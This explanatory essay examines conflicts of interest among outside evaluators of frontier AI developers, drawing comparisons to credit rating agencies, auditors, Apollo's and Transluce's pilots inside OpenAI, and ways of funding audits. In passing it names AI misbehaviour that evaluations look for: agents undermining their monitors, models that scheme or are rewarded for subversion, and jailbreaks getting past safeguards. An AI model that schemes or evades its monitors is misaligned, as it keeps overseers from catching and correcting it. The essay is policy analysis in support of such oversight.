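Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but since the 1970s borrowers have mostly paid for them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into complicated securities could take them to whichever agency would rate them highest. An official US inquiry found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

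Some of those ratings reflected honest mistakes about house prices, but there is also evidence of bias. Duflo and colleagues describe a study of one agency where the staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the staff who dealt with customers. Another study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

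An AI evaluator depends heavily on each customer because there are few frontier developers. If it tests models for five developers at $4 million each, losing one costs it a fifth of its revenue.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to be paid up front. OpenAI has a similar rule for its evaluators. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator may still worry about getting the next contract.

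Lawmakers have tried to keep financial auditors independent mainly by limiting what else they can sell to the companies they audit. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred many of these services and created a board that can investigate and fine audit firms. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The reform reduced auditors' conflict of interest but did not end it, because companies still choose and pay them.

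### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, led a proposal to bring similar rules to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside experts to use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

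The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

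Until the higher levels are feasible, a developer could mislead even a completely honest auditor.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose their financial ties and would standardise their contracts so that developers could not shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on developers.

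The 48 authors include staff of Apollo, METR, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain from a larger market for audits. But many of the rules would restrict the authors' own organisations, which makes the proposal more credible.

Under the proposal, auditors would also set their own criteria. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable when attackers could exploit the finding. The list of areas is more worrying, because an evaluator that asks only the customer's questions may leave out the most important one.

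### Apollo's rules and its work inside OpenAI

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These are good rules on money, but Apollo enforces them itself.

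The OpenAI pilot, in which six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months, is a better test of access and publication. It followed developers' promises in September 2026 to let outside evaluators in. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access".

The actual access is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the outside assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

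An employee who knows about a problem may hesitate to tell Apollo if OpenAI will find out. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion. If the report is inconclusive, OpenAI could still say that outsiders had looked and found no proof of a problem.

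Apollo has better terms on publication. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's terms as confidential.

In the pilot, Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and one on its other questions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

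Suppose Apollo Research finds no sign of subversion but could not examine half of the training records. Leaving that gap out of the report would mislead readers, and Apollo's right to explain the limits of its review should prevent that. Apollo has also been willing to withhold a verdict. It lists a February 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for which it declined to give a formal assessment.

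### Shareholders and possible buyers

Goodfire's position is more complicated than Apollo's. It is assessing OpenAI while OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which could benefit from a harsh finding, owns some of Goodfire's shares. Goodfire might also have had reason to be gentle, because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. That is good evidence that Goodfire does not base every decision on money.

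Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to fix problems during training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The assessment can be very useful without being independent, as long as nobody presents it to the public as impartial.

An evaluator's venture investors eventually need to sell their shares, and an AI developer may be the highest bidder. The evaluator could therefore follow every rule about fees and still avoid offending the developer most likely to buy it at a high price. Brundage and colleagues' waiting periods for people could be extended to companies. An evaluator could promise not to sell itself to any developer within, say, three years of evaluating that developer, though investors would probably pay less for its shares as a result.

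Apollo's investors create a smaller conflict. Macroscopic Ventures bought shares in Anthropic's early rounds and later invested in Apollo. If it still owns shares in both, it could gain from a favourable report on Claude. A small shareholder is unlikely to sway an evaluation, but the rules Apollo published in 2025 cover only money from developers and the interests of individual staff, not investors who own part of both Apollo and a developer. If Apollo published its investors' stakes in developers, readers could judge how serious the conflict is.

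### Selling monitors and judging them

Apollo sells Watcher, its monitor for coding agents, and also wants to evaluate the monitors that developers build for themselves. Jotautaitė's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, published by Apollo, proposes six claims about those monitors for outside evaluators to test. It focuses on whether anyone would notice an agent undermining its monitor, and whether the developer would properly disclose the incident.

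Apollo Research knows a great deal about how monitors fail, partly because it builds one, called Watcher. Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* says Watcher checks trillions of tokens of agent activity a month. But Apollo's commercial interest in Watcher could bias its judgement in either direction. If a developer might buy Watcher, Apollo has a reason to be lenient with that developer. If a developer's own monitor competes with Watcher, Apollo gains by finding fault with it. Frightening findings about coding agents could also help Apollo sell Watcher to businesses that use those agents.

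Separate teams would reduce the temptation, but Apollo's teams have the same chief executive, Hobbhahn, whom Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists under "Monitoring & Product". Apollo could instead copy the accounting rule and refuse to sell Watcher to any developer it evaluates. It would lose few customers, since most businesses that use coding agents do not train frontier models. But Apollo would still have an interest in finding fault with developers' own monitors, which compete with Watcher, so another organisation should judge them. OpenAI has already made a preliminary agreement with METR for such an assessment.

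Apollo's conflict of interest is much weaker when it studies whether training makes a model scheme, because Watcher, the monitor it sells, does not compete with a training method. So Apollo can probably judge some questions fairly while selling Watcher, but someone else would need to check its verdict on a rival monitor.

### Whether nonprofits escape the problem

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing its internal alignment tests. It accepts no payment for the work and has no shares to sell. But according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI also pays for the computing and can request redactions.

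Transluce, a nonprofit, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those models may be the most dangerous. Apollo, a company that normally charges for its work, is due to publish a report covering internal deployment. Nonprofit status has therefore not guaranteed Transluce more freedom to publish.

Transluce has negotiated some useful protections. It will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring complaints to that committee. The committee oversees OpenAI but belongs to a foundation whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so it is not fully independent either.

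Public evaluators face the same problem with access. Britain's AISI does not need OpenAI's fees, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own outside testing had confirmed that the safeguards blocked the serious jailbreaks, and the public had to rely on that account.

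Nonprofits and public bodies avoid the pressure to win sales and find an acquirer. But an evaluator's access and ability to publish depend more on the terms of its agreement than on its legal form.

### Who else could pay

| Who pays | Who would choose the evaluator | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| A pooled fund | The fund's managers, or a lottery | Large contributors influence the managers |
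| Government | A public agency | Politicians cut the budget or change priorities |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer cares little about losses above its policy limit |

A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. If ten developers each paid in $5 million a year, the fund could spend about $4.2 million auditing each one and have $8.3 million left, enough for a second evaluator to repeat a fifth of the work. The fund could choose evaluators by lottery from those qualified for each kind of audit. Developers would probably object to sharing secrets with a company they had not chosen, and there may be too few qualified evaluators for a real lottery.

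The AI industry already has a pooled fund, but it is not independent enough to pay for audits. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with over $10 million. An outside institute ran the fund until the institute began winding down in 2025. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, then took over, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund pays for research rather than audits, and one of its grants went to Apollo to build monitors that detect scheming. Apollo's rules bar separate grants from companies it evaluates, but it is less clear how they apply to money those companies have pooled.

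A government could pay evaluators from taxes or from a levy on developers. Unlike a voluntary fund, it can also require developers to open their records. Illinois will require the largest developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. But a legal duty needs enforcement. In Gujarat, plants that skipped their audit risked losing water and electricity, yet about 30 percent of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year. Some of those plants had closed or said they were exempt.

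Insurers have a better reason than developers to want an accurate report, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The investors who used to pay for credit ratings had a similar incentive. An insurer would want to know whether an agent is likely to leak customer data, but it has much less reason to pay for a four-month search for subversion, because the policy limit caps its losses.
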